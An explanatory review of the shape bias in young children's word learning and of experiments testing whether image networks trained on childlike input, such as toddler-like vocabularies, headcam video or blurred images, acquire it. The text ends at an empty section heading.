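# Can training on childlike visual input give neural networks a shape bias?

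## What is the shape bias, and how is it measured?

The shape bias is the tendency to group or name objects by their shape rather than by their texture, colour or size. Developmental psychologists first measured it in young children, who extend a newly learned name to other things of the same shape but not to things that share only surface appearance or size. Neural networks that recognise images often have a texture bias instead, meaning that they classify an object by its surface pattern when its shape points to a different category. One obvious difference between children and networks is what they have seen, so several research groups have trained networks on material closer to a child's experience to find out whether they develop a shape bias.

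### The child's task

The standard experiment comes from Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones's 1988 paper, *The importance of shape in early lexical learning*. An experimenter shows a child an unfamiliar object, says "This is a dax", and asks which other objects are daxes. Some of the test objects have the same shape as the first but a different material or size, while others have the same material and size but a different shape. The experimenters invented both the object and the word, so the child cannot rely on prior knowledge of either.

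The original dax was a roughly U-shaped piece of wood about 5 centimetres wide. Van der Zee, Zulch and Mills (2012), who adapted the materials for a Border Collie in *Word Generalization by a Dog (Canis familiaris)*, give further details. The alternative textures were cloth-covered wood and sponge, and the sizes were in the ratio 1 : 1.25 : 4. Two-year-olds, three-year-olds and adults chose between two objects while the dax stayed in view. In another form of the task, the experimenter asked about each test object separately, "Is this a dax?"

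Children gave the name to objects of the same shape and refused it to objects of a different shape. Their tolerance for other changes was considerable. Smith and Pereira (2009), in *Shape, Action, Symbolic Play, and Words*, report that children still accepted a same-shaped object 100 times the size of the original, and Yoshida and Smith, in *Known and Novel Noun Extensions*, add that a change from wood to metal mesh did not put them off either. (A hundredfold difference is more than the 1 : 4 range above would give, even by volume, so it presumably comes from a different set of objects.)

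The design also had a control condition in which the experimenter presented the same objects without naming them and asked which ones were alike. The children's choices were then no longer systematic. As Smith, Jones and Landau (1996) recall in *Naming in young children*, children attended to selected properties when they interpreted a new word, but not when they judged similarity without one. It is less clear whether the bias is specific to naming. In *How Specific is the Shape Bias?* (2003), three-year-olds also chose by shape when the experimenter asked for an object "of the same kind". The two findings need not conflict, since only the question about kinds asks about categories.

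Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues review thirty years of this research in *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation*. They concede that the early experiments had small samples and weak statistics by today's standards, but they consider the shape bias robust because many laboratories have since found it. Its strength varies with the objects, the wording and the child's age. Three-year-olds learning English weigh texture as well as shape if the object has eyes, and hearing "some dax" instead of "a dax" draws their attention to the material if the thing is not solid. According to Smith and Pereira, children of 12 to 18 months do not attend to shape systematically when naming things, and the habit grows between 18 and 30 months.

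The task does not force learners to choose by shape. Gable, a Border Collie, could fetch 43 objects by name. After ten minutes with a dax, he chose the dax-sized object over a larger one in all ten trials, and shape had no reliable influence on his choices. After 39 days with the object, he leaned towards texture. Gable was only one dog, but his results show that a learner can acquire dozens of object names without acquiring the child's rule for extending them to new objects.

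Yoshida and Smith describe that rule as the second of two levels of learning. A child who has seen several balls can form a first-order generalisation, that balls are round, and will then recognise a new ball. A child who has learned many such names can also conclude that object names in general apply to things of similar shape. The dax task tests this second-order generalisation, because both the object and its name are new. A network that recognises new photographs of balls very well has shown only the first-order generalisation.

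### How an image network learns

A neural network for images runs the brightness and colour values of the pixels through a long chain of simple calculations, arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, which are adjusted during training, then combines the results and passes them to the next layer.

In training with labels, every picture comes with the right answer. The usual collection is ImageNet, which holds about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. For each photograph, the network produces 1,000 probabilities, one per category. The training program compares them with the label and adjusts every weight slightly to make the correct category more probable, then moves on to the next batch of pictures. Nothing in this procedure favours shape. If coat pattern distinguishes two animals as reliably as outline does, the network can learn to use the pattern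 instead.

Self-supervised learning trains a network without labels that name what each picture shows, so it needs a different target. One common method makes two altered versions of the same photograph, for example by cropping it in two places and changing the colours, and adjusts the weights so that the network produces similar outputs for both. The method also needs a safeguard to stop the network from producing the same output for every picture, which would meet the target but be useless.

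Studies in this area often use two kinds of neural network. A convolutional network (CNN) applies the same small filters across the whole picture. Early layers respond to things like edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine those responses over larger areas. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the picture into square patches and learns how the patches relate, including those far apart. A typical input of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 patches if each is 16 pixels wide.

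Whatever its design, the network converts a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, near its top layer. ResNet-50, a CNN used in many of these experiments, has an embedding of 2,048 numbers. The network's later calculations give similar results for pictures with similar embeddings. To find out what information an embedding contains, researchers often use a linear probe, which means they freeze the network's weights and train one simple classifier on the embeddings alone. If the probe can tell cups from shoes, the embeddings contain information that separates them. But this does not show whether the network would favor shape or texture when the two conflict, so researchers need a separate test in which they do.

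### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, first tested for shape by removing texture, using black silhouettes and line drawings that kept only the edges. CNNs recognised the silhouettes much less well than people did, and did even worse on the line drawings. But the networks had been trained on photographs, with no line drawings, so they might have failed because the pictures were unfamiliar, not because they neglected shape.

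The researchers therefore built pictures with a full surface texture that conflicts with the object's shape. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface pattern of another. Their best-known example is a photograph of a cat repainted with the texture of elephant skin. ResNet-50 assigned a probability of 71.1% to "tabby cat" for the original photograph. For the repainted version, it assigned 63.9% to "Indian elephant", and no kind of cat was among its top three guesses.

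The full test has 1,280 such images, 80 for each of 16 everyday categories such as bottle, car, chair and dog. Geirhos and colleagues made them only from object pictures and texture samples that all four of their networks had classified correctly, so a network that answered "elephant" had already recognised the cat in the original picture. Ten adults saw each image for a fraction of a second, followed by a patch of visual noise to limit further processing. They then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. The researchers told them that no answer was right or wrong and did not mention shape or texture in the instructions.

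The networks answered in ImageNet's 1,000 categories, which the researchers mapped to the same 16. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022) explain in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* that this is fair to both networks and people, because ImageNet distinguishes over a hundred breeds of dog, while people most readily say "dog".

The score counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

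cue-conflict score = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose a network classifies 100 images, giving the shape category for 30, the texture category for 50 and another category for 20. Its score is 30 / (30 + 50), or 37.5%, because the 20 other answers are excluded. A much worse network, with 3 shape answers, 5 texture answers and 92 others, would also score 37.5%. The score therefore has to be read alongside the share of all answers that matched either shape or texture. Geirhos and colleagues note that a substantial fraction of their images seemed hard for both people and networks, so this matters in practice.

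| Who classified the images | Shape answers | Texture answers |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

All four networks are CNNs trained on ImageNet, and their shape scores were between 53 and almost 79 percentage points below the adults'. AlexNet, the oldest and least accurate of the four, came closest to the adults. This gap started the debate, partly because many researchers had assumed that CNNs relied on shape. CNNs were a leading model of human object recognition, and were commonly thought to assemble edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. In 2017, Samuel Ritter and colleagues had even reported a childlike shape bias in CNNs, but their experiment compared shape with colour, and a network that prefers shape to colour can still prefer texture to shape.

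One reason for the texture bias may be that networks can classify many ImageNet photographs by texture alone, so they don't need to learn shape. Geirhos and colleagues report results for a modified ResNet-50 that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to show the outline of a cat. Its top five guesses still included the right category for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary version. The same team found that ResNet-50 could learn to rely on shape when they changed the training images. That finding makes children's visual input interesting, because children also rely on shape but don't learn from ImageNet.

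### The triplet test

The cue-conflict test requires a network that can sort images into the 16 named categories. Many networks can't, including any trained without labels, unless someone trains a classifier on top. The test is also rather unlike the dax task, in which a child compares objects. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, designed a test that is closer to the child's task and needs no category names.

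Each trial uses three images. The anchor plays the part of the dax. The shape match has the anchor's shape with a different texture, and the texture match has the anchor's texture with a different shape. A match has to be exact: two images made from different photographs of cats do not count as having the same shape. The researchers pass each image through the network separately, stop at the last layer before the output, and read off the three embeddings. They then measure how close each match lies to the anchor by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their overall size. It equals 1 when the directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles:

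cosine similarity of A and B = (A · B) / (length of A × length of B)

Here A · B means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

This example uses embeddings with three entries, though real ones have hundreds or thousands. The anchor is (1, 2, 2), the shape match is (2, 2, 1) and the texture match is (2, −1, 2). Each has length 3. The cosine similarity between the anchor and the shape match is (2 + 4 + 2) / 9, or about 0.89. Between the anchor and the texture match, it is (2 − 2 + 4) / 9, or about 0.44. The shape match is closer to the anchor, so the trial counts as a shape decision.

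The network's score is the number of shape decisions divided by the number of trials. A network that makes 700 shape decisions in 1,000 trials scores 70%, and one with no preference would score about 50%. Every trial counts, because one of the two similarities is practically always larger. But the score ignores the size of the difference, so a similarity of 0.81 for the shape match and 0.80 for the other image still counts as a full shape decision. For one set of images, Tartaglini and colleagues drew 28 triplets for each of 1,200 anchors, 33,600 in all, and repeated the draw three times. They also tried two other measures of distance, with very similar results.

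The two tests measure different things, and the same network can be texture-biased on one and shape-biased on the other. Like the children's test, the triplet test presents an anchor object and two candidates, but it doesn't give the anchor a name such as "dax". In that respect it resembles the control in which children judged likeness without a name, where their choices were not systematic. A high triplet score shows that shape weighs heavily in the network's embeddings. It does not show second-order generalisation, which would require the network to rely on shape because an object has been given a new name.

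### Three kinds of childlike input

ImageNet is a poor stand-in for what children see. Smith and Slone (2017) point out in *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?* that adults took and framed the photographs, so the pictures reflect what looks good to adults. "Childlike" input can differ from ImageNet in three ways, and an experiment may change one without changing the others.

One way to make training data more childlike is to use the kinds of objects that toddlers hear named. Toddlers hear names for balls, cups and spoons, and most of these early names each cover objects that are similar in shape. ImageNet's categories, by contrast, include a long list of dog breeds. An experimenter can imitate a toddler's vocabulary by changing the categories and labels, even if the pictures are completely artificial.

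Another is the views a child sees, which depend on where the child sits or crawls, which way the head turns and what the hands are holding. Smith and Slone report that recordings from cameras on infants' heads show a very few kinds of object over and over, and that after the first birthday they include long stretches in which a single object dominates the scene. Such headcam video supplies the views without the naming. One of the networks that Tartaglini and colleagues tested had learned without labels from this kind of video, recorded from one child's perspective between the ages of 6 and 32 months.

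The last is the effect of immature eyesight on the image. Young infants have blurred, low-contrast vision that sharpens over months and years. Blur removes fine surface patterns sooner than the overall form of a large object, which gives some reason to expect it to push a learner towards shape. Experimenters can imitate immature eyesight by applying a filter to any picture, including an ImageNet photograph of a dog breed that few toddlers could name.

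## What in children's experience could produce the shape bias?

Children begin to choose by shape at about the age when they are learning their first hundred object names. Linda Smith, Larissa Samuelson and others have developed one explanation, the attentional learning account, in which hearing many object names trains a child to attend to shape whenever somebody names a thing. Rival explanations start from what children understand about kinds of object, or from what speakers need to tell apart. The disagreement matters for the network experiments because each explanation implies that a different part of a child's experience produces the bias.

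### Learning from names

*Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention* (Smith, Jones and colleagues, 2002) divides the process into four steps. The child first attaches names to particular objects, such as "ball" to one ball. The child then makes a first-order generalisation about each name, followed by a second-order one, that names go with shape. This second generalisation usually holds for early English vocabulary, because the first 300 nouns that children learn are mostly names for solid artefacts, and adults judge that the things each noun covers share a shape. In the last step, the new expectation makes further names easier to learn. Smith and Slone give the example of a two-year-old who hears the name of a green tractor working in a field, and from then on recognises red tractors and antique ones but doesn't extend the name to trucks.

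Smith and colleagues expect that children could learn to follow any property that reliably goes with names, since nothing in this mechanism favours shape itself. They mention an experiment in which young children learned to extend names for artificial objects with eyes by shape and texture together. On this account, the shape bias comes from the vocabulary that children happen to hear.

To test whether names cause the bias, the researchers taught 17-month-olds names for objects grouped by shape, before the bias normally appears. In the first experiment, eight of the sixteen children came to the laboratory once a week for seven weeks to learn four made-up names: "wif", "zup", "dax" and "lug". Each name went with two objects of the same shape that differed in size, colour and texture. The child, a parent and an experimenter played with each pair for five minutes, during which the experimenter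 named each object at least ten times. Halfway through, the experimenter brought out an object of a different shape that matched one of the pair in colour and the other in texture. The experimenter said that it was not a wif, for example, and put it away. The training took less than two and a half hours in total.

In week 8, the experimenter held up one of the training objects, named it, and asked the child to find another among three new objects, one matching it in shape, one in colour and one in texture. The trained children chose the shape match 88% of the time, while the eight untrained children chose it 36% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing. In week 9, the objects and names were all new, as in the original dax task. The trained children still chose by shape on 70% of trials, against 34% for the untrained children, so training on four categories had been enough to produce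 the second-order generalisation.

The training also affected the children's vocabulary outside the laboratory. According to checklists their parents filled in, the trained children gained an average of 41.4 object names in eight weeks, and the untrained children gained 13.8. Both groups had started with roughly 16 to 18 object names, and they did not differ in how many other words they learned.

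A second experiment addressed the possibility that parents who had watched the training had named more things at home. It also separated the effect of the names from that of the categories. Twenty-four new children, in three groups of eight, attended six weekly sessions. One group received the original training. Another played with the same pairs of same-shaped objects but heard no names, only remarks such as "here is one, here is another". The third group heard names, but the experimenter re-sorted the eight objects so that two names went with a colour and two with a texture.

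| Training | Familiar categories: choices by the property that defined them | New objects and new names: choices by shape |
|---|---|---|
| Names, with categories alike in shape | 66% | 65% |
| No names, with categories alike in shape | 62% | 32% |
| Names, with categories alike in colour or texture | 67% | 34% |

All three groups learned what the objects they played with had in common, but only the children who received both names and same-shaped categories applied a shape rule to new objects. By the fifth session their object vocabularies were larger than the colour-and-texture group's, and by the seventh they were also larger than the no-name group's. The no-name result is especially relevant to networks trained without labels, because those children saw the same pairs and learned to attend to their shapes but did not acquire a rule for new objects.

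The groups had only eight children each, and the vocabulary figures depend on parents' reports. Smith and colleagues also concede that their categories were neater than most real ones, which may have sped up the learning. The children also received an explicit counterexample in every play session. The experiments are good evidence that names for same-shaped things can produce the bias, but weaker evidence that the bias usually arises this way.

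Gershkoff-Stowe and Smith (2004), in *Shape and the first hundred nouns*, followed eight children who had no such training. They tested the children every three weeks from an average age of 17 months, when each could say fewer than 25 nouns. As the children learned nouns, they began to attend to shape when the experimenter taught them a new word. Over the same period, they began to produce new nouns faster outside the laboratory. The four steps would lead to this timing, but so would another change that helped children both attend to shape and learn nouns, such as an improvement in how they see objects.

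### Seeing shape before naming by it

The learning account assumes that children can see what the members of a category have in common. A kitchen chair and an overstuffed armchair have different outlines, and are alike in shape only in that both have a seat and a back in the same arrangement. Yee, Jones and Smith (2012), in *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias*, call this assumption a major gap in the theory. They investigated whether children learn to recognise such shapes before or after they develop the shape bias in naming.

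They built "caricatures" of familiar things, such as a hammer and an ice cream, from two to four simple blocks of Styrofoam painted grey. A caricature keeps the main parts of an object in the right places and removes all surface detail. Fifty-five children aged 18 to 24 months tried to pick a named caricature out of three, and also did a version of the dax task. Each task had eight trials, and a child passed with five correct choices. Children with small, medium and large vocabularies all did better with the caricatures than on the dax task. Among those who passed the dax task, between 70% and 92% also passed with the caricatures, depending on the vocabulary group. Passing with the caricatures predicted success on the dax task much less reliably. Of the children who passed with the caricatures, only 33% in the group with the smallest vocabularies and 75% in the group with the largest also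 passed the dax task.

Another ten children did both tasks every three weeks for up to six months. On average, they first passed the caricature task at session 4.8 and the dax task at session 6.2, and only one child passed them in the opposite order. The difference between the averages narrowly missed statistical significance, and Yee and colleagues accept that an easier naming task might reverse the order. They think recognising overall shape most likely either helps the naming bias develop or develops alongside it. Vocabulary seems to matter too, because children who knew more nouns when they first passed the caricature task tended to acquire the naming bias sooner afterwards.

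Brain recordings also link shape recognition to vocabulary. Borgström, Torkildsen and Lindgren (2015), in *Event-related potentials during word mapping to object shape predict toddlers' vocabulary size*, showed Swedish toddlers a cartoon, its black silhouette or a few isolated details from it, and then played a word that did or did not fit. They measured the N400, an electrical brain response that changes with how well a word fits its context. At 20 months, the response to words after silhouettes varied with a child's vocabulary size and predicted how many words the child would say at 24 months. Isolated details did not prepare the children for the words at either age.

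It is less clear how children learn to recognise overall shape. Yee and colleagues suggest that children need to see varied examples of each category and to see objects from many angles, which toddlers can do by turning toys over in their hands.

### Shape as a clue to kind

In *How Specific is the Shape Bias?*, Gil Diesendruck and Paul Bloom argue that names and shape are linked only indirectly, because children take object names to refer to kinds of thing and treat shape as good evidence of kind. Shape is good evidence because objects with the same function or biology tend to have similar shapes. If this is right, children should choose by shape whenever a question is about kinds, even if nobody mentions a name. They should also stop relying on shape when they have better evidence.

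The experimenters showed Hebrew-speaking children an object and three possible matches: one that matched it in shape, one in colour and one in material. They did this with four sets of objects, so a child who guessed would choose the shape match 1.33 times on average. Each figure below is the average for 14 to 16 children.

| Question | Shape choices out of 4, age two | Shape choices out of 4, age three |
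|---|---|---|
| Which of these is also a Patoo? | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Which of these is of the same kind? | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Which of these goes with this? | 1.4 | 1.9 |

In a further experiment, three-year-olds learned a fact about the object instead of a name. When the fact would probably hold for the whole kind, such as being made in a certain factory, children extended it by shape 2.7 times out of 4. When it was about one particular object, such as having been a birthday present, they did so 2.0 times out of 4. This lower rate was still above chance, which Diesendruck and Bloom had not expected. They suggest that the children suspected there was a right answer and defaulted to shape, but they admit this explanation is ad hoc.

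Other researchers have changed what children know about an object without changing how it looks. *Word learning is 'smart'* (Booth and Waxman, 2002) reports that three-year-olds extended new names by shape alone when they heard the objects described as artefacts, but responded differently when the descriptions of the same objects suggested animals. Truxaw and colleagues (2006) report that children will disregard shape if they learn what an artefact is for, especially if the experimenter emphasises its function. A simple association between names and shape cannot explain these results. A richer set of associations might, since children could have learned to connect words in the descriptions with texture or function.

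Strong evidence supports the kind account as a description of what children do from about two and a half. It explains much less about where the bias comes from, which Diesendruck and Bloom say they did not study. Their two-year-olds averaged 2 years and 8 months, more than a year older than the children in the training experiments, so a habit that began with names could have broadened by then. But the failure of the no-name training doesn't refute the kind account, since those toddlers may have learned that two objects were of one kind by hearing a shared name.

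Evidence about children's earliest words fits the learning account less well. *They call it like they see it* examined the names children gave things spontaneously, including children aged 17 to 24 months. It concluded that children may name objects by shape from the time they start saying words, and that the tendency may not be specific to words. Yee and colleagues also mention experiments in which much younger infants attended to shape during naming, regardless of vocabulary size. Names may therefore strengthen a tendency that already exists in a weaker form.

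### Why the language contains so many shape-based names

If children learn the bias from adults' words, we still need to explain how those words came to follow shape. Portelance, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *The Emergence of the Shape Bias Results from Communicative Efficiency*, propose that they do so because of what speakers need to communicate. An efficient vocabulary is no more complicated than it must be for listeners to identify what a speaker means, so it should mark the distinctions people need most often. People often need to refer to what an object does, and the shape of something like a hammer largely determines its use.

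They tested the idea with pairs of neural networks, a speaker and a listener, that had to invent a vocabulary. The speaker received a picture of an object and produced a string of arbitrary symbols. The listener used the string to pick the same object, shown from a different angle, out of a set of four. The 320 possible objects combined ten shapes, eight colours, two materials and two sizes. In some rounds, the four objects differed only in shape, so the pair could succeed only if the message carried information about shape. The researchers varied the proportion of these "shape games" and chose the objects in all other rounds at random.

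Without any shape games, the networks developed a colour bias, meaning that the listener did better when the objects differed only in colour than when they differed only in shape. As the proportion of shape games rose, performance on shape improved and performance on colour fell, until the networks had a strong shape bias. The researchers then trained 14 generations of networks, each learning partly from the one before. The shape bias survived when 40% of the rounds were shape games, but when every round was random it had disappeared by the last generation, even though the original teachers had a strong shape bias.

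These networks did nothing equivalent to the dax task, because the same 320 objects appeared in training and testing and no network had to extend a new name to a new object. The experiment also mainly compared shape with colour, since only two materials provided differences in texture. It is a better explanation of how a language could come to classify things by shape than of how a toddler learns to expect names to follow shape. Portelance and colleagues present communicative need as an addition to learning from caregivers' words, so the two accounts are compatible.

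### Differences between children, languages and laboratories

If experience produces the bias, children with different experience should differ in how they extend names to new objects. Kucker and colleagues report that children who know relatively many names for solid things that are alike in material, such as chalk and ice, are less likely to choose by shape. They also report that children who are late to talk often have a weak shape bias, and that a few of them prefer texture.

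The language a child is learning also matters. Japanese uses different verbs to say that a living or a non-living thing is present, which gives children a frequent cue to the distinction. At two, children learning Japanese extend names for animal-like objects by shape and texture together, whereas children learning English rely on shape. In one experiment, the objects' only animal-like feature was four short pieces of pipe cleaner that could be seen as limbs. When the sentence children heard also contained the relevant Japanese verbs, Japanese-speaking children accepted only objects that matched in both shape and texture, while English-speaking children went by shape, as they would for an artefact.

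Small changes in procedure can also alter the result of a shape-bias test. When the experimenter asks about one deformable object at a time, children tend to accept a match in either shape or material, but when they must choose between two objects, they tend to prefer the shape match. A warm-up game with balls of Play-Doh makes them more likely to attend to material. Sitting in a highchair, where they usually encounter food and other messy substances, has the same effect on sixteen-month-olds. Kucker and colleagues conclude that many apparent failures to replicate the shape bias reflect differences like these.

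That is plausible, but several of these researchers helped develop the learning account, and it is risky to treat every departure from it as another effect of experience, because an account that can accommodate any result after the fact is hard to test. The training experiments are therefore stronger evidence than the comparisons between groups of children, because in the experiments the researchers chose the experience beforehand and predicted its effect.

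Bakopoulou, Lorenz and colleagues ran a more recent study, *Vocabulary and automatic attention*, that was larger than most of the early ones. They tested 66 British children aged 17 to 31 months and included 55 in the main analysis. The children again preferred shape to material, and those who could say more nouns chose shape more often. The correlation was 0.32, so vocabulary size accounted for about a tenth of the variation between children, compared with 19% in Yee and colleagues' larger sample. Most of the variation must come from something else, perhaps including which nouns a child knows.

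Bakopoulou and colleagues also recorded where the children looked, frame by frame. Before the experimenter said the name, children looked equally at the two test objects. Afterwards, children with larger vocabularies looked quickly at the object they later chose, while children with smaller vocabularies switched back and forth more. The quick looks fit the idea that names come to direct attention automatically, but they don't show how this develops.

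### What each account predicts for a network

The attentional learning account leads to the most definite prediction. A network that learns to name a toddler's set of objects, most of them from categories whose members share a shape, should extend a new object's name by shape and then need fewer examples to learn further categories. A proper test would also include one network trained on the same pictures without names and another trained with names that follow colour or texture. Neither should develop the second-order generalisation, just as the toddlers in those conditions did not. By the same reasoning, unlabelled headcam video could teach a network what particular things look like, but not how names extend to new ones.

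Yee and colleagues' results suggest that a network may also need to be sensitive to the arrangement of an object's parts before it can learn a shape bias from a childlike vocabulary. If it recognises chairs by their upholstery, it has no common shape to generalise from. Training on many views of each object or on blurred images might provide this sensitivity. If the sensitivity must come first, a network should succeed with caricatures before it succeeds on the dax task.

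On the kind account, a network that learns only from pictures lacks much of the information a child uses, because it cannot learn from them what an artefact is for or what its maker intended. It might still match children's choices when shape is the only evidence, but its choices should differ from theirs when a description or a demonstration of function would change a child's mind. A high shape score would therefore not show whether this account or the attentional one is right.

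If communicative need produces the shape bias, the training task should affect a network's bias more than the images do. Networks trained on identical images should develop different biases depending on how often the task requires them to distinguish objects that differ only in shape. Even a network trained on an accurate recording of what a toddler sees could then develop a texture bias, if texture were enough to complete the task.

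## Can a network learn the bias from a toddler-sized set of named objects?

Small neural networks can learn to favour shape from a few dozen labelled objects, as long as the labels follow shape. The earliest networks received objects as lists of features, and later ones received pictures. The results support a central part of the attentional learning account. They are weaker evidence that a toddler's real surroundings would have the same effect, because the experimenters decided what counted as a shape and how closely the names followed it.

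### Networks trained on lists of features

Samuelson, Gasser and Smith (1997), in *Statistical Regularities In Input Lead To A Naming Bias*, built a network with one group of units for words, one for grammatical context and one for properties such as shape, colour and rigidity. All three groups connected to a hidden layer, which combined their information. The researchers taught the network four successive sets of words under two conditions, and it developed a shape bias only when the sets followed the growth of children's vocabularies between 18 and 30 months.

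In *Statistical regularities in vocabulary guide language acquisition* (2002), Larissa Samuelson found that the regularities among early nouns were strong enough to give a network a shape bias, but the network also applied it to non-solid substances, which older children tend to name by material. Using a second simulation, she traced the error to the large majority of shape-based names in the vocabulary. Samuelson then taught toddlers 12 categories typical of early vocabularies, and they developed an early shape bias with the same error. Toddlers who learned an atypical set of nouns, or no new nouns, did not develop the bias.

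Colunga and Smith (2005), in *From the Lexicon to Expectations About Kinds*, asked whether one network could learn both rules, grouping solid things by shape and non-solid things by material. Their network strengthened the connections between units that were active at the same time. Its input was a word, a pattern for shape, a pattern for material and a unit that marked the thing as solid or non-solid. In the first simulation it learned 20 names, half for solid things alike in shape and half for non-solid things alike in material. Before training, ten such networks had no preference between shape and material. Afterwards, eight of the ten followed both rules with new things, and the other two had learned only one.

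Real vocabularies are less regular than that. Bubbles are non-solid but alike in shape, soap is solid but alike in material, and muffins are alike in both. Colunga and Smith built a second training set of 24 categories that matched the proportions in 149 early English nouns, including the exceptions. All ten networks learned both rules. However, they had favoured material for non-solids even before training, because the researchers had given non-solid things a narrow range of shapes, like that of real spills and smears.

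That side effect led to the prediction that toddlers who know few names should extend a name by material when a non-solid substance lies in a natural mound or smear, but not when somebody has formed it into a sharp-edged figure. Twelve children aged 18 to 28 months behaved this way. The model therefore did more than reproduce a known result, but its success here depended on the researchers' assumption about shapes, not on anything the network had learned.

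Sims, Schilling and Colunga (2013), in *Beyond modeling abstractions*, trained later networks of the same type on the vocabularies of individual children. They sorted the nouns each child knew by solidity and by what the members of each category had in common, then scaled the proportions to 100 words so that vocabulary size could not affect the result. Every network trained on an early talker's vocabulary developed a shape bias for solid objects. Most of those trained on a late talker's vocabulary did too, and several of these overextended the bias to non-solids. In a laboratory test, late-talking toddlers as a group had a robust shape bias for solids, and four of the nine also applied it to non-solids. This robust bias is hard to reconcile with the weak one that Kucker and colleagues report for late talkers, so the match between networks and children is only partial.

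### How eight objects could be enough

These models show that a network can learn a general rule about names from the names of particular things, but it is hard to see from their connection weights why that generalization is justified. *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) treats it as a problem of statistical inference. An overhypothesis is a belief about what more specific beliefs should look like. The paper's main example, from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, is a stack of bags of marbles. Someone who has emptied several bags and found each to be all black or all white will expect the next bag to be uniform too, and can predict the rest of its marbles after seeing just one.

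Object categories take the place of bags in the model, and shape, colour and texture each take the place of marble colour. For each property, the model estimates two things. The number α describes how much members of one category vary, with a small α meaning that they are nearly all alike. The list β gives the frequency of each value across all categories. If a learner sees one member of a new category, the probability that the next member has the same shape is

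(1 + αβ) / (1 + α)

where β here is the overall frequency of that particular shape. Suppose there are ten equally common shapes, so that β is 0.1. If α is 0.1, the probability is 1.01 / 1.1, or about 92%. If α is 10, it is 2 / 11, or about 18%. Learning the shape bias amounts to discovering that α is small for shape and larger for colour and texture.

Kemp and colleagues gave the model the same evidence as the toddlers in the original naming experiment, two objects from each of four categories. Like the children, it favoured the shape match for new members of those categories and, slightly less strongly, for completely new objects. For a fixed number of objects, the model learns the general rule best from two examples each of as many categories as possible. One example per category gives no information about variation within categories, and further examples of the same category add less than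 a new category would.

A good deal of knowledge is built into the model, which receives shape, colour and texture as separate properties and can recognise an unfamiliar shape as a shape. The model also fails to explain why toddlers who played with the same objects without hearing names did not learn the general rule, since it can learn the rule without names if it is given the groups of objects. Kemp and colleagues suggest that those toddlers may not have realised that each pair formed a category.

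### Feinman and Lake's simple network

Feinman and Lake (2018), in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, measured how much training a neural network needs to make the same step. Their first experiment represented each object as 60 ones and zeros, 20 each for shape, colour and texture. The network passed these through a hidden layer of 30 units and chose a name. Objects with the same name had exactly the same shape, but the researchers shuffled colours and textures at random among the objects.

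Both tests copied the children's task. The network processed an exemplar and three other objects, one matching it in shape, one in colour and one in texture. The researchers took the network's choice to be the object whose hidden-layer response was most similar to the exemplar's, using cosine similarity as in the triplet test. In the first-order test the exemplar came from a learned category, and in the second-order test every shape, colour and texture was new. An untrained network chose the shape match on 35% of second-order trials, close to the 33% expected from guessing. Feinman and Lake set 70% as the threshold for a substantial shape bias.

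A training set might contain four names, "wif", "dax", "zup" and "lug", with three objects each. All the wifs have one shape and all the daxes another, but a red object may be a wif or a lug. Because colour predicts the name poorly, training mainly strengthens the connections that carry information about shape. The training procedure also penalises large weights, which discourages reliance on unnecessary details. Feinman and Lake found this penalty critical when the training set was small.

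The network is now shown an object with a new shape, colour and texture. Suppose, for simplicity, that its hidden layer responds three times as strongly to shape as to colour or texture, and that two different shapes, colours or textures have nothing in common. The response to the new object then has a squared length of 9 + 1 + 1 = 11. An object that matches it only in shape has a cosine similarity to it of 9/11, or 0.82. One that matches only in colour or only in texture scores 1/11, or 0.09, so the network chooses the shape match. If the hidden layer responded equally to all three properties, each of these matches would score 1/3 and the network would have no basis for choosing.

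The example also shows why the preference extends to new shapes. The network did not have to learn what shape is, because its input units already encode it. A new shape is a new pattern on the same 20 units, and training has already strengthened the connections from them.

### From coded features to pictures

The second experiment used a small CNN with two layers of filters and images, 200 pixels square, of coloured polygons on a white background. Before training, the network chose shape on 38% of second-order trials, colour on 42% and texture on 20%. Feinman and Lake averaged their results over ten training runs, and the table gives the smallest training sets they report as enough for the network to pass the 70% threshold.

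| Network | Named categories | Examples of each | Objects in total | Second-order shape choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, coded features | 2 | 6 | 12 | 71% |
| Simple network, coded features | 4 | 3 | 12 | 80% |
| CNN, pictures | 4 | 12 | 48 | 70% |
| CNN, pictures | 8 | 6 | 48 | 75% |
| CNN, pictures | 32 | 3 | 96 | 74% |

Both networks needed fewer objects to pass the first-order test than the second-order one, which fits the order of steps in the attentional learning account. With four categories, the CNN needed four times as many examples as the simple network. The simple network did better with four categories of three examples each than with two categories of six, as Kemp and colleagues' model would predict. The CNN did not benefit in the same way from having many categories with few examples each, since it needed 96 pictures when each category had only three. A plausible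 reason is that it had to learn to extract shape from pixels before it could learn that shape matters, and several examples of one shape in different colours help with that.

These numbers are tiny compared with ImageNet's, and 48 pictures is a plausible amount of experience for a toddler. But the network went through its training set 400 times, so it had far more practice than it would have had from seeing each picture once.

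When Feinman and Lake trained the CNN with names that followed colour, it developed a colour bias. It needed only two categories with three examples each to reach 73% colour choices on the second-order test. Colour is easier to learn because a single pixel can reveal it. This control rules out the possibility that any training with names would have pushed the network towards shape. Similarly, the toddlers who learned names for colours and textures did not acquire a shape rule.

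### Does the bias speed up word learning?

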